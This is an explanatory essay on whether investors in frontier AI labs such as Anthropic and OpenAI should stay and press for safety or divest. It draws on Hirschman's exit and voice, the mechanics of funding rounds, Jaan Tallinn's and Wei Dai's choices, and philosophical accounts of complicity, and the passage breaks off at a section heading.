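# Engage or divest: whether influential investors should stay in risky AI labs

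## What it means to engage with an AI lab or to divest from it

An investor who objects to a company's conduct can engage or divest. Engagement means keeping the holding and using talks, votes, a board seat or contract terms to press for a stated change in that conduct. Divestment means selling the holding, or ruling out future purchases, because of the conduct rather than the expected return. Churches, universities and pension funds have argued over this choice for decades, most prominently about companies that operated in apartheid South Africa and about producers of coal, oil and gas.

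Investors in frontier AI labs now also face the choice between engaging and divesting. These labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, develop the most capable general AI models and need enormous amounts of outside money. By early 2025, Microsoft had put about $13.75 billion into OpenAI, while Amazon had put $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion into Anthropic, according to public figures collected in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission staff study. Investors like these have far more influence than an ordinary shareholder. An investor's influence may come from a board seat, a vote, a contract, a supply of computing power or just a good reputation.

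### Warnings from inside the labs

Divestment campaigns usually start with outsiders who allege a harm that the company's managers deny or play down. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades disputing that cigarettes cause cancer. In AI, the heads of the companies themselves warn of a danger to all of humanity. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the UN Security Council that badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" (The Korea Times, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, warned the same meeting that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (The New Republic, *Tech Bosses Warn U.N. AI Is “Risk to Humanity as a Whole”*). Earlier that month, Altman had called the risk of human extinction "unacceptable" in an interview (The Straits Times, *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s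 biggest names sound the alarm*).

Some of their employees are blunter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that Jacob Coxon, who had worked on model training at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had left, and that two colleagues who stayed had replied. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He added that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning systems far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic team leader, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees are more concerned.

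These statements are all judgments rather than measurements. Amodei's is conditional on bad management, and Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, though not an unusual one in his field. Nolan notes that the typical respondent in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Not every investor believes the warnings. Michael Burry, who made his name betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crisis, dismissed them as "hype and puffery" and a cover for slowing growth, The Straits Times reported. But an investor who has heard the head of the company describe such a risk cannot later claim not to have been warned, whatever probability they assign to it. The warnings may soon appear in formal documents as well, because companies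 that list their shares in the United States must publish a prospectus that discloses the risks, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have been preparing to list.

The people giving the warnings also give a reason to keep building. Marks wrote that companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Amodei promised the Security Council that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each new system safe, but said the problem was bigger than any one company. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, rejected this excuse at the same session. In Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*, he calls the race "the product of choices, choices made by the companies themselves". If he is right, funding the race is also a choice, and investors have to answer for it. If the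 labs are right that rivals would build the same systems anyway, one investor's refusal may accomplish little, and a stake may be better used to influence the lab most willing to listen.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The standard vocabulary for these decisions comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He asked what people do when a company or organisation they deal with gets worse. Customers can exit by buying elsewhere, and members can exit by leaving. Both can also use voice, which means complaining to management or another authority in the hope that things improve. *Effective Voice* (Frey and Schneider, 2020) traces how these terms have since spread to subjects as varied as labour relations, migration and the psychology of couples. For a shareholder, exit means selling shares or refusing to buy them, and engagement is a form of voice.

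Hirschman was mainly interested in how exit and voice affect each other. He thought that exit is usually simple, while voice takes time, effort and sometimes money, so people who can leave easily tend not to argue. One of his examples was the Nigerian state railway. Customers with complaints could send their goods by truck instead, and the customers most able to make trouble for the management were the first to go. The railway could draw on public funds, so the lost revenue did it little harm. Something similar could happen at an AI lab if the shareholders who worry most about safety sell first and the shares pass to people who worry less.

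Equally important, a complaint carries more weight when the person making it might leave. A lab's managers have more reason to listen to a backer who may sit out the next funding round than to one who will obviously join it. So the possibility of exit can strengthen voice, although actual exit ends most of it. Economists have built formal models of both effects. Some investors can't easily threaten to leave. *Exit strategies*, in strategy+business, points out that managers whose funds follow a share index cannot sell in protest without departing from the index, which leaves them with voice alone.

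Loyalty, Hirschman's third term, is the attachment that keeps people in an organisation longer than a cool comparison would justify. He wrote that it "holds exit at bay and activates voice", which is useful when the member then fights for improvement. Hirschman also observed that members who have considerable power in an organisation, or merely think they do, tend to grow fond of it. An influential investor can therefore stay in an AI lab because they feel listened to, whether or not anything has changed.

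Frey and Schneider, writing about online communities, distinguish effective voice, which produces a binding result through a known procedure, from affective voice, which can only move or persuade. A vote is effective voice, and the debate before it is affective. They do not rank one above the other, and a well-timed private conversation may well change more than a lost vote. The distinction is still useful for checking claims of influence. An investor who can call the founder has affective voice, while one with a veto over some decision can block it even if the founder stops taking their calls.

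### Four acts of exit, and where the money goes

People who say that an investor should "pull out" of an AI lab may mean that it should refuse to make a first investment, decline to join a later funding round, sell its existing shares to someone else, or end a contract to supply the lab with computing power or other inputs. The effects on the lab differ greatly, depending mostly on who receives the money when shares change hands.

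Suppose an AI lab issues 100 new shares and a venture fund buys them for $10 million. This is a primary purchase, and it gives the lab $10 million more to spend on chips and salaries. Two years later, the venture fund sells the shares to a pension fund for $30 million. This is a secondary purchase. The venture fund receives the $30 million and the pension fund receives the voting rights, but the lab's bank balance doesn't change. The same would be true if the venture fund had sold in protest rather than for profit.

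A sale can still affect the lab indirectly by lowering its share price. In the example, the pension fund paid $300,000 a share. If enough protest selling pushed the price down to $200,000, the lab would have to issue 150 new shares instead of 100 to raise its next $30 million, and its existing owners would give up a larger part of the company for the same cash. Whether protest selling moves prices anywhere near that much is a disputed empirical question.

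An investor who refuses a first investment in an AI lab withholds new money from the lab until another investor supplies it. The investor also gives up any voice the shares would have brought.

Declining to invest in a later round is a milder step, because the investor keeps what it already owns. Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI by September 2024 and reportedly added $750 million in October as part of a $6.6 billion round. If it had declined, OpenAI would have been short about 11 percent of that round until another investor supplied the money, and Microsoft would have kept its earlier stake, slightly diluted. A refusal by such a major backer could also unsettle other investors, who might suspect that it knows something they don't.

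Ending a supply contract can hurt a lab more than any sale of shares. The FTC's staff found that the partnerships they studied require AI developers to spend a large portion of the cloud company's investment on that company's own services, which the staff call circular spending. Part of the investment is therefore, in practice, access to the investor's data centres. A cloud company could sell all its shares and still supply the computing on which the lab trains its next model, or keep its shares and cut the supply if the contract allows it. The staff also describe contractual and technical barriers to changing supplier, so a lab that lost its supply could not quickly move its work elsewhere.

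A stock-market listing involves both kinds of purchase. In an initial public offering, the company can sell new shares while earlier holders sell old ones. After the first day, nearly all trading is secondary, so the buyer's money goes to a previous owner. In September 2026, Anthropic was reportedly aiming to list by mid-October at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and was in talks to bring in the chipmaker Nvidia as an anchor investor, a large buyer that commits before the general sale. How much of an anchor investor's money reaches the company depends on how many of the shares are new.

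### Kinds of investor and their means of influence

A mission-motivated early backer invests in a lab at least partly in the hope that it will develop AI more safely than others would. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, is the best-known case. Such a backer often knows the founders personally and may have a board seat, or an observer seat that lets them attend meetings and read the papers but not vote. As later rounds bring in larger sums, the backer's percentage shrinks. The influence that remains is reputational, because a lab that advertises its concern for safety could lose credibility if one of its first supporters publicly said that the concern had gone.

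Venture funds rely more on written terms. They commonly negotiate for a board seat, regular financial information and a veto over certain decisions, such as a sale of the company or the creation of shares that rank above their own. These vetoes protect the value of the investment and do not normally cover how a company trains or tests its products. A venture fund must also return money to its own investors after a set number of years, so it will eventually give up its stake, whatever it thinks of the lab.

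Strategic investors have the widest set of tools. These are companies such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google that invest in a lab and also supply it, buy from it or sell its models. The FTC found terms that include equity, shares of revenue, consultation and exclusivity rights, and in some cases board seats. Cloud partners also receive information that other shareholders do not, such as data on model performance and the lab's finances, and the agreements may allow the companies to place engineers in each other's offices. The FTC's study grouped and anonymised much of its evidence, so a given term may not apply to every partnership, and its confidential material ends in September 2024. Still, it shows that a strategic investor could know a good deal about a lab's work and could attach conditions to something the lab badly needs. The investor might not use that position to promote safety. All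 three cloud companies develop AI models themselves, and the FTC's staff thought that they might use what they learn from the labs to build competing products.

Pension funds and sovereign wealth funds are even larger, but their ties to the labs are usually less direct. Many own shares in Microsoft, Amazon or Alphabet, Google's parent company, rather than in Anthropic or OpenAI, so they have to press the cloud company to press the lab. They can vote at shareholder meetings, publish their reasons, and lend or withhold the respectability that comes with their name. Some state investors are much more directly involved in the industry. MGX, an AI investment firm owned by the United Arab Emirates, backed the Stargate data-centre project alongside OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. A state with its own ambitions in AI may have aims for a lab that are unrelated to caution.

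In every group, a share's voting power depends on its class. Anthropic, for example, has issued classes with different voting rights.

### Selling because the price is too high

Large investors also cut their holdings for reasons unrelated to what a company does, though headlines can make this look like a protest. In October 2026 several newspapers relayed a Financial Times survey of big pension funds that held a smaller proportion of American shares than global indices do. According to Lider's *Veliki mirovinski fondovi smanjuju izloženost američkim dionicama*, a Croatian report on the survey, the British fund People's Pension had 49 percent of its main global share portfolio in the United States, down from 53 percent at the end of 2025 and compared with about 64 percent in a standard world index. Australian Retirement Trust and La Caisse of Quebec had made similar choices.

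The funds said they were worried that a few AI-related giants had become too expensive and too large a part of the market. Vincent Delisle of La Caisse named "AI risk" as one of the most important factors in how the fund divides its share investments, but he was talking about whether the companies' profits can keep growing, not about human survival. Australian Retirement Trust still saw opportunities in data centres, energy and other businesses that serve AI, according to Dünya's Turkish article *Dev fonlar ABD hisselerini azaltıyor*. None of this is divestment, because the funds had not objected to how the companies behaved. The managers of Microsoft or Nvidia could not win them back by promising to behave differently.

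Selling for financial reasons can even discourage caution. On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, AI-linked shares fell around the world. Shares in SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, fell as much as 13.2 percent. Analysts quoted by The Straits Times worried about who would pay for new data centres if development slowed. At least some investors sold that day because the labs might become more careful.

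Motives overlap when a fund sells because it expects an AI disaster, or the regulation that would follow one, to destroy the value of its shares. By the definition used here, that is still a financial decision, not divestment. In practice, a fund has divested if it is waiting for the company to change what it does before buying again, rather than for the shares to become cheap enough.

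## The case for staying and steering

An investor can believe the warnings and still hold the shares. A sale would not stop the lab, the reasoning goes, and would leave it with one fewer owner who worries about what it builds. In full, the argument has five premises:

1. The lab will raise the money it needs whether or not the concerned investor takes part.
2. The concerned investor therefore takes the place of an indifferent one.
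3. A stake brings information about the lab and access to the people who run it.
4. Information and access sometimes change what the lab decides.
5. An investor who leaves gives them up for good.

The claims about funding and replacement make up the displacement argument, which is that the lab will get the money anyway, so it should come from someone who cares about safety. The other claims explain why it matters who the owner is. The case for staying doesn't require a safe lab or a powerful investor. If leaving achieves nothing, even a slight chance of improving one important decision, such as how long to test a dangerous model before release, makes staying the better choice.

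### Jaan Tallinn's plan

Jaan Tallinn has acted on this argument at two frontier labs and has talked openly about how it went. He put the argument in its best-known form in a 2023 interview for Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, saying he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". By then he had invested more than $100 million in more than 100 startups.

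Tallinn's fear of AI seems to have come before his investments in it. In March 2009 he spent four hours in a San Francisco airport restaurant with Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays on the danger of AI he had been reading, and left convinced that the danger was real. DeepMind started the following year. *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020) instead traces Tallinn's concern to his experience as a DeepMind investor, but his own account, that the fear came first, is consistent with the dates. He became an early backer of DeepMind and sat on its board. He also offered to pay for safety research at OpenAI, though Semafor reports that he never put money into the company.

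Tallinn also funded safety research at a company in which he had a smaller investment. His investment company owned just under 9 percent of Faculty AI, a London firm that builds machine-learning systems for businesses and governments. In 2018 and 2020 he donated cryptocurrency worth about $750,000 in total to Faculty for research on making AI fairer and easier to understand. Faculty's chief executive told Kahn that the money had helped the firm hire several safety experts. Paying for a change is easier than persuading a company to make it, but Faculty is not a frontier lab, and the same sum would buy very little at OpenAI or Anthropic.

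When Tallinn heard that Dario Amodei was leaving OpenAI to start his own company, he got in touch immediately. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that Anthropic's founders left partly because they thought OpenAI paid too little attention to safety. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. He did not take a board seat himself, but argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, a safety researcher he trusted to represent his worries. In April 2026 he explained on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, Manifold, that a seat would have been a conflict of interest and would have interfered with his work at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit he co-founded that campaigns on AI risk.

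Tallinn has also tried not to speed the labs up. On an earlier Manifold episode, in 2024, he said that for this reason he was "always like a small investor". Leading a funding round is hard to reconcile with that. The lead investor usually negotiates the price and terms, and other investors treat the leader's name as a recommendation, so even a small investment by the leader can attract a lot of money from others.

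### "Plan A failed"

In early 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause frontier development for six months. Anthropic and other labs that Tallinn had funded did not sign. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company had a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn told Semafor that "Plan A failed" and complained that people who were worried in private avoided any public step that would address the problem.

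Tallinn still rated Anthropic the most safety-conscious lab he had seen, and pointed out that it had held back its chatbot, Claude, to deal with safety concerns. But he thought the leading companies were moving so fast that even careful ones could no longer keep AI under control, and he now wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train new models. An unsigned letter is thin evidence about an investor's influence, and so is the delay to Claude, which he did not claim to have caused. His verdict does more to weaken the case for staying by suggesting that even if a concerned investor does help to make one lab more careful, that may not be enough.

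Tallinn had a further worry about Anthropic from the beginning. He was glad to see a lab that focused on safety, but he told Semafor that "this is proliferation", because another competitor might make everyone go faster. In a 2026 interview, he recalled that Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had once hoped to build a comfortable lead, then stop and use it to make AI safer. According to Tallinn, this plan stopped working once OpenAI, and then Anthropic and xAI, had entered the race, which would mean that one company he funded helped to undermine the strategy of another.

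The displacement argument assumes that the lab will exist anyway, so it does not justify investing in a founding round, when investors help decide whether there will be one more lab. Those investors can reply that the founders would have found the money elsewhere, but that claim about the supply of capital at the time needs its own evidence.

Tallinn kept investing after 2023. A year later he gave Manifold the same reasons as before: to have a voice in the companies and to displace investors who do not care. He has since added another reason, that the profits can pay for safety work.

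### Large funds make the same argument

Tallinn's reasoning is standard among large investors, who developed it in disputes about oil, tobacco and weapons. Aviva Investors' *Voice and exit* (2018), from a British asset manager, warns that "less conscientious shareholders" may replace those who sell. CalPERS (2026), the pension fund for California's public employees, says in its divestment policy that selling often results in "a mere transfer of ownership", and that sellers lose their ability as owners to press the company to act responsibly. An older CalPERS fact sheet calls this ability a "seat at the table". *Divestment Policy* (2017), from CalSTRS, the state's pension fund for teachers, makes the same argument.

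These funds have other reasons to prefer engagement. CalPERS estimated that its divestments had cost it nearly $8 billion by mid-2016, and the law requires it to put its members' pensions first. Its policy shows that the displacement argument is popular, but that is weak evidence that the argument is right. The scholarly paper *Three questions about engagement and exclusion in responsible investment* disputes the claim that refusing to hold a company's shares reduces an investor's influence over it. The paper also suggests that funds may have moved towards engagement for bureaucratic and political reasons. This is plausible, since a fund can hold many meetings with companies and report them to its members without showing that any company changed.

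The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an international investor network, gives a reason for staying that seems to fit AI better than most industries. Spreading their money protects investors from the failure of one company, but it does not protect them from a danger that would damage every company at once. A fund that sells its oil shares still owns everything else that climate change would harm. Likewise, a fund that sold its stake in an AI lab would remain exposed to whatever the lab built, and would have one less way to influence it.

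In the same 2022 paper, the PRI accepts that selling is sometimes more sensible, such as when insiders control a company's votes or when its product is itself the problem. Engagement might improve working conditions in a clothing company's supply chain, but it will not make cigarettes healthy. An AI lab could resemble either the clothing company or the cigarette maker. An investor can reasonably ask a lab to test its models more thoroughly, guard them better or release them later. But if building ever more capable AI is itself the danger, the investor is asking the lab to give up its business. By 2023 Tallinn was leaning towards the second view. He said of the work Anthropic was doing, "I'm not sure if anyone should be."

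### Threatening to leave

Hirschman's point that the possibility of exit strengthens voice gives investors another reason to stay for now, since they can't threaten to sell shares they have already sold. Fidelity International, another asset manager, argues that divestment works better as leverage in stalled talks than as a first step. The PRI recommends that investors escalate through private talks, joint action with other shareholders, formal proposals, votes against directors and possibly a lawsuit before they sell.

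An investor's threat to sell is useful only if managers believe it and would mind the sale. CalPERS's policy forbids sales in response to divestment campaigns unless the holding is imprudent or the law requires a sale, so managers can expect the fund to complain but keep its shares. The PRI notes that in other cases, managers who expect a critic to sell may simply wait until it has gone.

An investor can also threaten to withhold new money while keeping its existing shares. Some shareholders in listed companies already keep their shares and votes but refuse to buy the companies' new bonds, an approach the PRI cites under the slogan "Engage our equities, deny our debt". Similarly, an investor in an AI lab could keep its stake but join the next funding round only if the lab changes its conduct.

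The threat of leaving is strong partly because leaving is hard to reverse. An investor can stay now and sell next year, but may not be able to return after selling. This is a concern at a private lab, where the founders largely choose who may invest and don't have to give a returning investor its old contract rights. It matters less at a listed company. If Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares, a former owner could buy shares again within minutes, though this would not restore a board seat or a supply agreement. The PRI recommends that sellers publish the improvements that would persuade them to buy again, and keep talking to the company in the meantime.

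### Which premises have to hold together

The premise about funding is in tension with the premise about influence. If a lab can easily replace an investor, it has little reason to take the investor's advice or fear its departure. A lab that badly needs the investor will listen, but the investor's money is then also helping it move faster. An investor can avoid this problem only if its influence comes from something harder to replace than money, such as the founders' trust, a contractual veto or a reputation for caring about safety that the lab wants to be associated with. Tallinn could claim at least some of these in 2021, but a pension fund that owns a fraction of a percent of Microsoft would have trouble claiming any.

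Displacement also requires the lab to turn away other investors' money. Suppose an AI lab plans to raise $100 million and a concerned investor offers $10 million. If the lab turns away $10 million from indifferent investors, the concerned investor's money fully displaces theirs. If the lab accepts $110 million instead, the concerned investor has displaced nobody and has given the lab 10 percent more to spend.

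A secondary sale avoids this difficulty because the lab receives no money. The argument is therefore stronger for an investor who keeps an old stake than for one who puts in new money, and stronger still for someone who buys existing shares from an indifferent owner.

The conclusion also requires that a better decision at one lab make the world safer, which is not among the five premises. Tallinn himself gave a reason to doubt this in his 2026 interview, when he said that a lab that slows down alone drops out of the race while the race continues. If so, an investor who persuades a lab to be careful may only determine which lab falls behind. Tallinn did find it hopeful that Anthropic had recently held back Mythos, its most capable model at the time, and he thought such restraint might ease the pressure on everyone else. He did not claim credit for the decision, and said that individual stakeholders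 had less of a voice as Anthropic's board grew.

Most investors are also one of many. A shareholder with 1 percent of the votes decides a vote only when the others are almost evenly split, so staying may make little difference even if all the premises are true. Its money may make little difference either, which is why small investors easily believe they do no harm. But if ten concerned investors had each put $10 million into a $124 million round, each would have supplied about 8 percent and could have said, perhaps correctly, that the lab would easily find a substitute. Together they would have supplied 81 percent, which the lab might have struggled to replace, so the premise about funding can be true of each investor but false of the group.

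Concerned investors who already own part of a lab have reason to act together. Ten owners who make the same demand and would all refuse to join the next funding round are much harder to ignore than one. The PRI warns that investors acting alone may struggle to influence a company, and recommends working with other shareholders before deciding to sell.

### Do insiders start to think like management?

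Critics of engagement object that insiders gradually adopt the outlook of the people they meant to influence. The investor likes the founders, gets richer as the lab grows, and needs the founders' goodwill to stay informed or to invest in the next round. Even an honest investor can see each compromise as a sensible way to preserve influence for a more important dispute, which may never come. A lab with such an investor could be worse off than one with an openly indifferent owner, because outsiders may assume that someone is monitoring it.

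Tallinn's record is inconclusive on whether investors are captured by the labs they fund. He told Manifold that he respects the heads of the leading labs and doesn't find it hard to be friendly with them. Yet while owning part of Anthropic, he supported a pause and, on the 2024 episode, called frontier experiments "completely reckless". When Hsu asked him then whether he tells Amodei to stop, he said he doesn't try because it wouldn't work. He may well have been right, but an investor won over by management would probably give the same answer, so it is difficult to tell realism from capture by what an investor says.

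The best defence is to set the conditions for staying before friendship and profit can affect the investor's judgement. An investor in an AI lab might decide, when it buys its stake, that the lab must let outside evaluators test each new frontier model before release. If the lab failed to do this once, the investor would object in private and set a deadline. After a second failure, it would criticise the lab publicly and vote against the directors responsible. If that changed nothing, it would refuse to invest more and sell its stake.

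Conditions like these need dates and facts that someone can check. Under the policy its staff were replacing by late 2023, CalSTRS would not consider a sale until it had "fully exhausted" all efforts at engagement. The policy set no deadline for this, so a company could delay a sale for years by agreeing to more meetings. The PRI recommends that investors write escalation steps into their policies and report publicly on progress, which makes it more embarrassing to drop a demand quietly.

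Even investors who publish their conditions can be captured, because they can also rewrite them. Someone with no stake in the lab would be a safer judge of whether it had met the conditions. But independence can reduce an investor's influence. When Tallinn declined a seat on Anthropic's board, he kept his freedom to campaign for a pause but gave up a director's vote on what the company did next.

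## The case for leaving, or for never investing

Anthropic also invited Wei Dai to join its first funding round, and he refused. He is a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money and for his work on decision theory, the study of rational choice. By his account, the round valued Anthropic at about $1 billion. When he described his refusal in detail in 2025, the company was planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion. He has since said that he doesn't regret refusing.

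He did not want to contribute to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or some equally permanent disaster. He also did not want to signal that starting another AI lab was a good idea, or that he trusted Anthropic's leaders to be careful enough. He had formed his view of Dario Amodei's attitude to safety from one of Amodei's private documents. Finally, he wanted to avoid a conflict of interest that might bias what he thought and said about the company.

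An investor could accept one of these reasons and reject the others. For example, an investor who thinks their money has no effect could dismiss the worry about contributing but still worry about signalling. Jaan Tallinn has raised a further argument against his own decision to invest, based on what would happen if every investor in the same position reasoned the same way. Wei Dai declined to use this argument.

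### Paying for a dangerous race

New money pays for chips and researchers, so an investor who supplies it may share responsibility for what the lab does with them. Philosophers call this complicity, which is moral responsibility for contributing to, or taking part in, a wrong that someone else commits. They disagree about which of the two makes someone complicit.

In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) count people as complicit if they voluntarily do something that contributes to another's wrongdoing and know, or are to blame for not knowing, that it does. They don't have to want the wrong to happen. *What is complicity?*, which draws on this account, gives the example of a researcher who develops a better facial-recognition algorithm and so contributes to later harm without joining in it. People who only condone a wrong, or keep company with those who commit it, add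 nothing to the harm, so their conduct may be shady but isn't complicity, as *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* explains.

By this test, an investor who buys new shares in an AI lab contributes to whatever the lab does next. Buying existing shares from a venture fund looks more like associating with the lab, apart from any effect the purchase has on the share price.

In *Complicity* (2000), the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz bases people's accountability for a collective harm on whether they took part in it. One of his main examples is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that no single crew made a noticeable difference to the destruction, but Kutz holds each airman accountable, "independently of the actual difference I make", because each intended to do his part in a joint attack. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, an essay on his work, adds that there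 would be something morally wrong with an airman who didn't care about the raid because he hadn't changed the number of deaths.

A venture fund that leads a round and helps the lab plan its next model participates in Kutz's sense. A teacher whose pension fund follows a share index probably doesn't, since she may not know she owns a little of Microsoft. Lawson (2013) would widen the principle to cover anyone who knowingly participates in a collective harm. That would include an investor who dislikes the race between labs but knowingly funds one of them.

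Complicity also comes in degrees. Lepora and Goodin propose a formula in which blame depends on the badness of the main wrong, the contributor's responsibility for their own act, the size of the contribution, and how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Tallinn knew the danger when he made his large contribution in 2021, but he shared only part of the lab's purpose, since he worried about speeding up the race. A fund that buys a few listed shares in an AI company contributes far less, though it may fully share the company's commercial aims.

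The hardest part of the formula to apply is the badness of the main wrong. Nobody can be complicit in an act that isn't wrong, and a catastrophe that may never happen is not yet a wrong. The best candidate is imposing risk. If a lab exposes everyone on Earth to a serious chance of death for profit, without their agreement, it arguably wrongs them even if they all survive. Anthropic's defenders would reply that a careful lab at the frontier lowers the total risk. If so, its investors are helping to prevent a wrong. But this can't be true of every lab in the race, so investors need a reason to think it is true of theirs.

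A person can profit from a wrong without contributing to it. Someone who inherits a stolen painting had no part in the theft, but many people would still think she owes the original owner something. A shareholder who bought existing shares may be in a similar position if part of the lab's value comes from risks it imposed on everyone else.

In 2025, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that private companies should develop advanced AI while investors around the world can buy their shares. According to *Open Global Investment*, a critique of the proposal, Wei Dai objected that it would reward lab leaders and early investors for increasing existential risk. Bostrom answered that society does not currently tax people for increasing this risk, that it might be bad to punish them retroactively for following the incentives of the time, and that praise and blame are better tools. His answer is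 about what governments should take from investors, so an investor could accept it and still feel bound to give the profits away.

### "Someone else would have paid"

Tallinn's main reply to the charge that he contributed is that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money. He believes that if he had refused to invest, venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start, possibly on better terms for the founders.

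This is a poor excuse for some acts. A getaway driver can't defend himself by proving that the gang had a second driver waiting. Kutz would reject the defence outright, because he thinks accountability doesn't depend on making a difference. Lepora and Goodin wouldn't accept it as a complete answer either, because they think an act that could contribute to a wrong is enough for complicity.

The defence that others would have supplied the money anyway is much stronger as a reason for choosing to invest. The people an AI lab endangers care whether the danger grows, and have little reason to care whose money paid for it. If refusing to invest makes no difference to them, the investor who refuses avoids complicity but gives up a chance to help. Others may also be willing to replace only part of an investment. If they would have supplied $9 million of an investor's $10 million, it would be odd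 to judge that investor as harshly as one whose full $10 million was money the lab would not otherwise have had.

But a trader who wants only to get rich from AI can argue, just as truthfully, that they were replaceable because the lab would have found the money elsewhere. Tallinn also has to show that having him as an investor was better for the world than having his substitute.

Lepora and Goodin hold that contributing to a wrong, though still wrong in itself, may be right if it is the only way to achieve a greater good. A medical charity that pays a militia for access to a hospital helps to fund the militia, but paying may be right if the patients would otherwise die. The charity can count the patients it treats, whereas an investor in an AI lab would have to point to a safety measure that the lab would not otherwise have taken and explain why investing was the only way to get it.

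Tallinn's factual claim is also open to doubt, at least for Anthropic's first two years. Forbes' *Investing Superstar Yasmin Razavi Turned A $75 Million Check* (2026) reports that venture capitalists were not keen on the company in 2021, when it had no public product and no revenue. Its first $1.1 billion came from billionaires, including Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Most traditional venture firms stayed away until Razavi's firm, Spark Capital, led a $450 million round in May 2023. The 20VC podcast episode *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026) is billed as explaining how 21 of 22 venture firms turned Anthropic down. Midha was a founding investor, though, and early investors in a successful company have an incentive to exaggerate how many others rejected it.

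Some evidence supports Tallinn's side. He says the founders did not want the venture firms' profit motive to shape their early strategy, so the shortage of venture money may partly have been their own choice. According to EA Forum's *Anthropic*, the first round also included Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, whose interest in AI went well beyond safety. A lab turned down by 21 investors can also still raise the money it needs if one large investor agrees.

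Anthropic could probably have replaced Tallinn if he alone had refused to invest in 2021, but it would have had far more trouble if all the wealthy people who backed it out of concern about AI had refused together. By 2023, the lab no longer depended on people who feared its technology. Google, Salesforce and Zoom's venture arm all joined the round that Spark led, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *Spark Capital Leads Anthropic $450M Series C*.

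### What a respected name lends to a lab

A lab that could easily replace an investor's money may not be able to replace the investor's reputation. An engineer deciding whether to join a new AI lab can't inspect its safety plans, but can see that a prominent critic of reckless AI development has invested, and may conclude that the lab takes safety seriously. Other investors and regulators may conclude the same. The lab gains this credibility whether the critic invests $100,000 or $10 million.

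Wei Dai noticed that Anthropic had invited several people from the rationalist and effective altruism communities, two overlapping movements that had worried about AI for years, to invest. He concluded that the company apparently wanted their implicit endorsement. The terms didn't fit the kinder explanation he considered, that it wanted people who would hold it to account. As he recalls them, small investors would have put their money into a special-purpose vehicle, a company set up to hold their shares. Its manager, who was not known for being especially worried about AI, would have cast all the votes.

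Anthropic explained that start-ups commonly do this, and Wei Dai agrees, but he points out that some investment vehicles let each investor direct their own share of the votes. His account is one person's memory of a private offer, and he is guessing at Anthropic's motive. If he remembers the terms correctly, though, investors like him would have given the lab their approval and received almost no formal voice in return.

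One participant in the online discussion suggested that a concerned investor could buy shares and say publicly that this was not an endorsement. Another replied that companies tend to exclude investors who criticise them from later rounds, and that most of Anthropic's early recruits had joined because people concerned about safety seemed to endorse it. Tallinn, who kept his shares while calling for a pause, is a counterexample to the claim about exclusion, though few investors have his wealth or reputation to protect them. The claim about recruits would be a strong argument if it were true, but it is one observer's impression, and checking it would require asking the early recruits why they joined.

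Tallinn agreed that signalling approval was a serious concern. It had made him hesitate when he invested, and he had discussed it with Eliezer Yudkowsky at the time. He thought it plausible, though unclear, that having investors who shared the founders' concerns had helped Anthropic to recruit. But when he imagined having refused to invest, the world did not seem obviously better to him, though he added that a difference might still become apparent.

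His reply is modest and doesn't settle the dispute. He doesn't see that refusing to invest would have been better, but that doesn't show that investing was better. Wei Dai could decide what he was willing to endorse without predicting the whole course of the industry.

But a private refusal sends a weak signal. Wei Dai seems to have first mentioned his in public in 2023, two years after the round. He explained that his view of Amodei came from a private document, and that discussing it earlier would have seemed rude. So in 2021 he withheld his approval without warning anyone. Engineers and other investors would have learned much more from a public refusal, though it would have hurt his relations with the founders somewhat.

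The argument that investing signals approval also weakens as a company grows. Few people would notice if one more fund bought Anthropic shares on a stock exchange, and a founding backer who sold after the listing would appear to be taking a profit. So a seller who wants to withdraw approval has to say publicly why they are selling.

Refusing to invest also protects a person's judgement, which was one of Wei Dai's reasons for refusing. Someone who had put $1 million into Anthropic at a $1 billion valuation would have owned shares worth $170 million at the valuation planned in 2025, before dilution by later funding rounds. If a government then proposed to halt frontier training, that person would have to judge the proposal on its merits while most of their wealth depended on the outcome.

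### If every concerned investor reasoned alike

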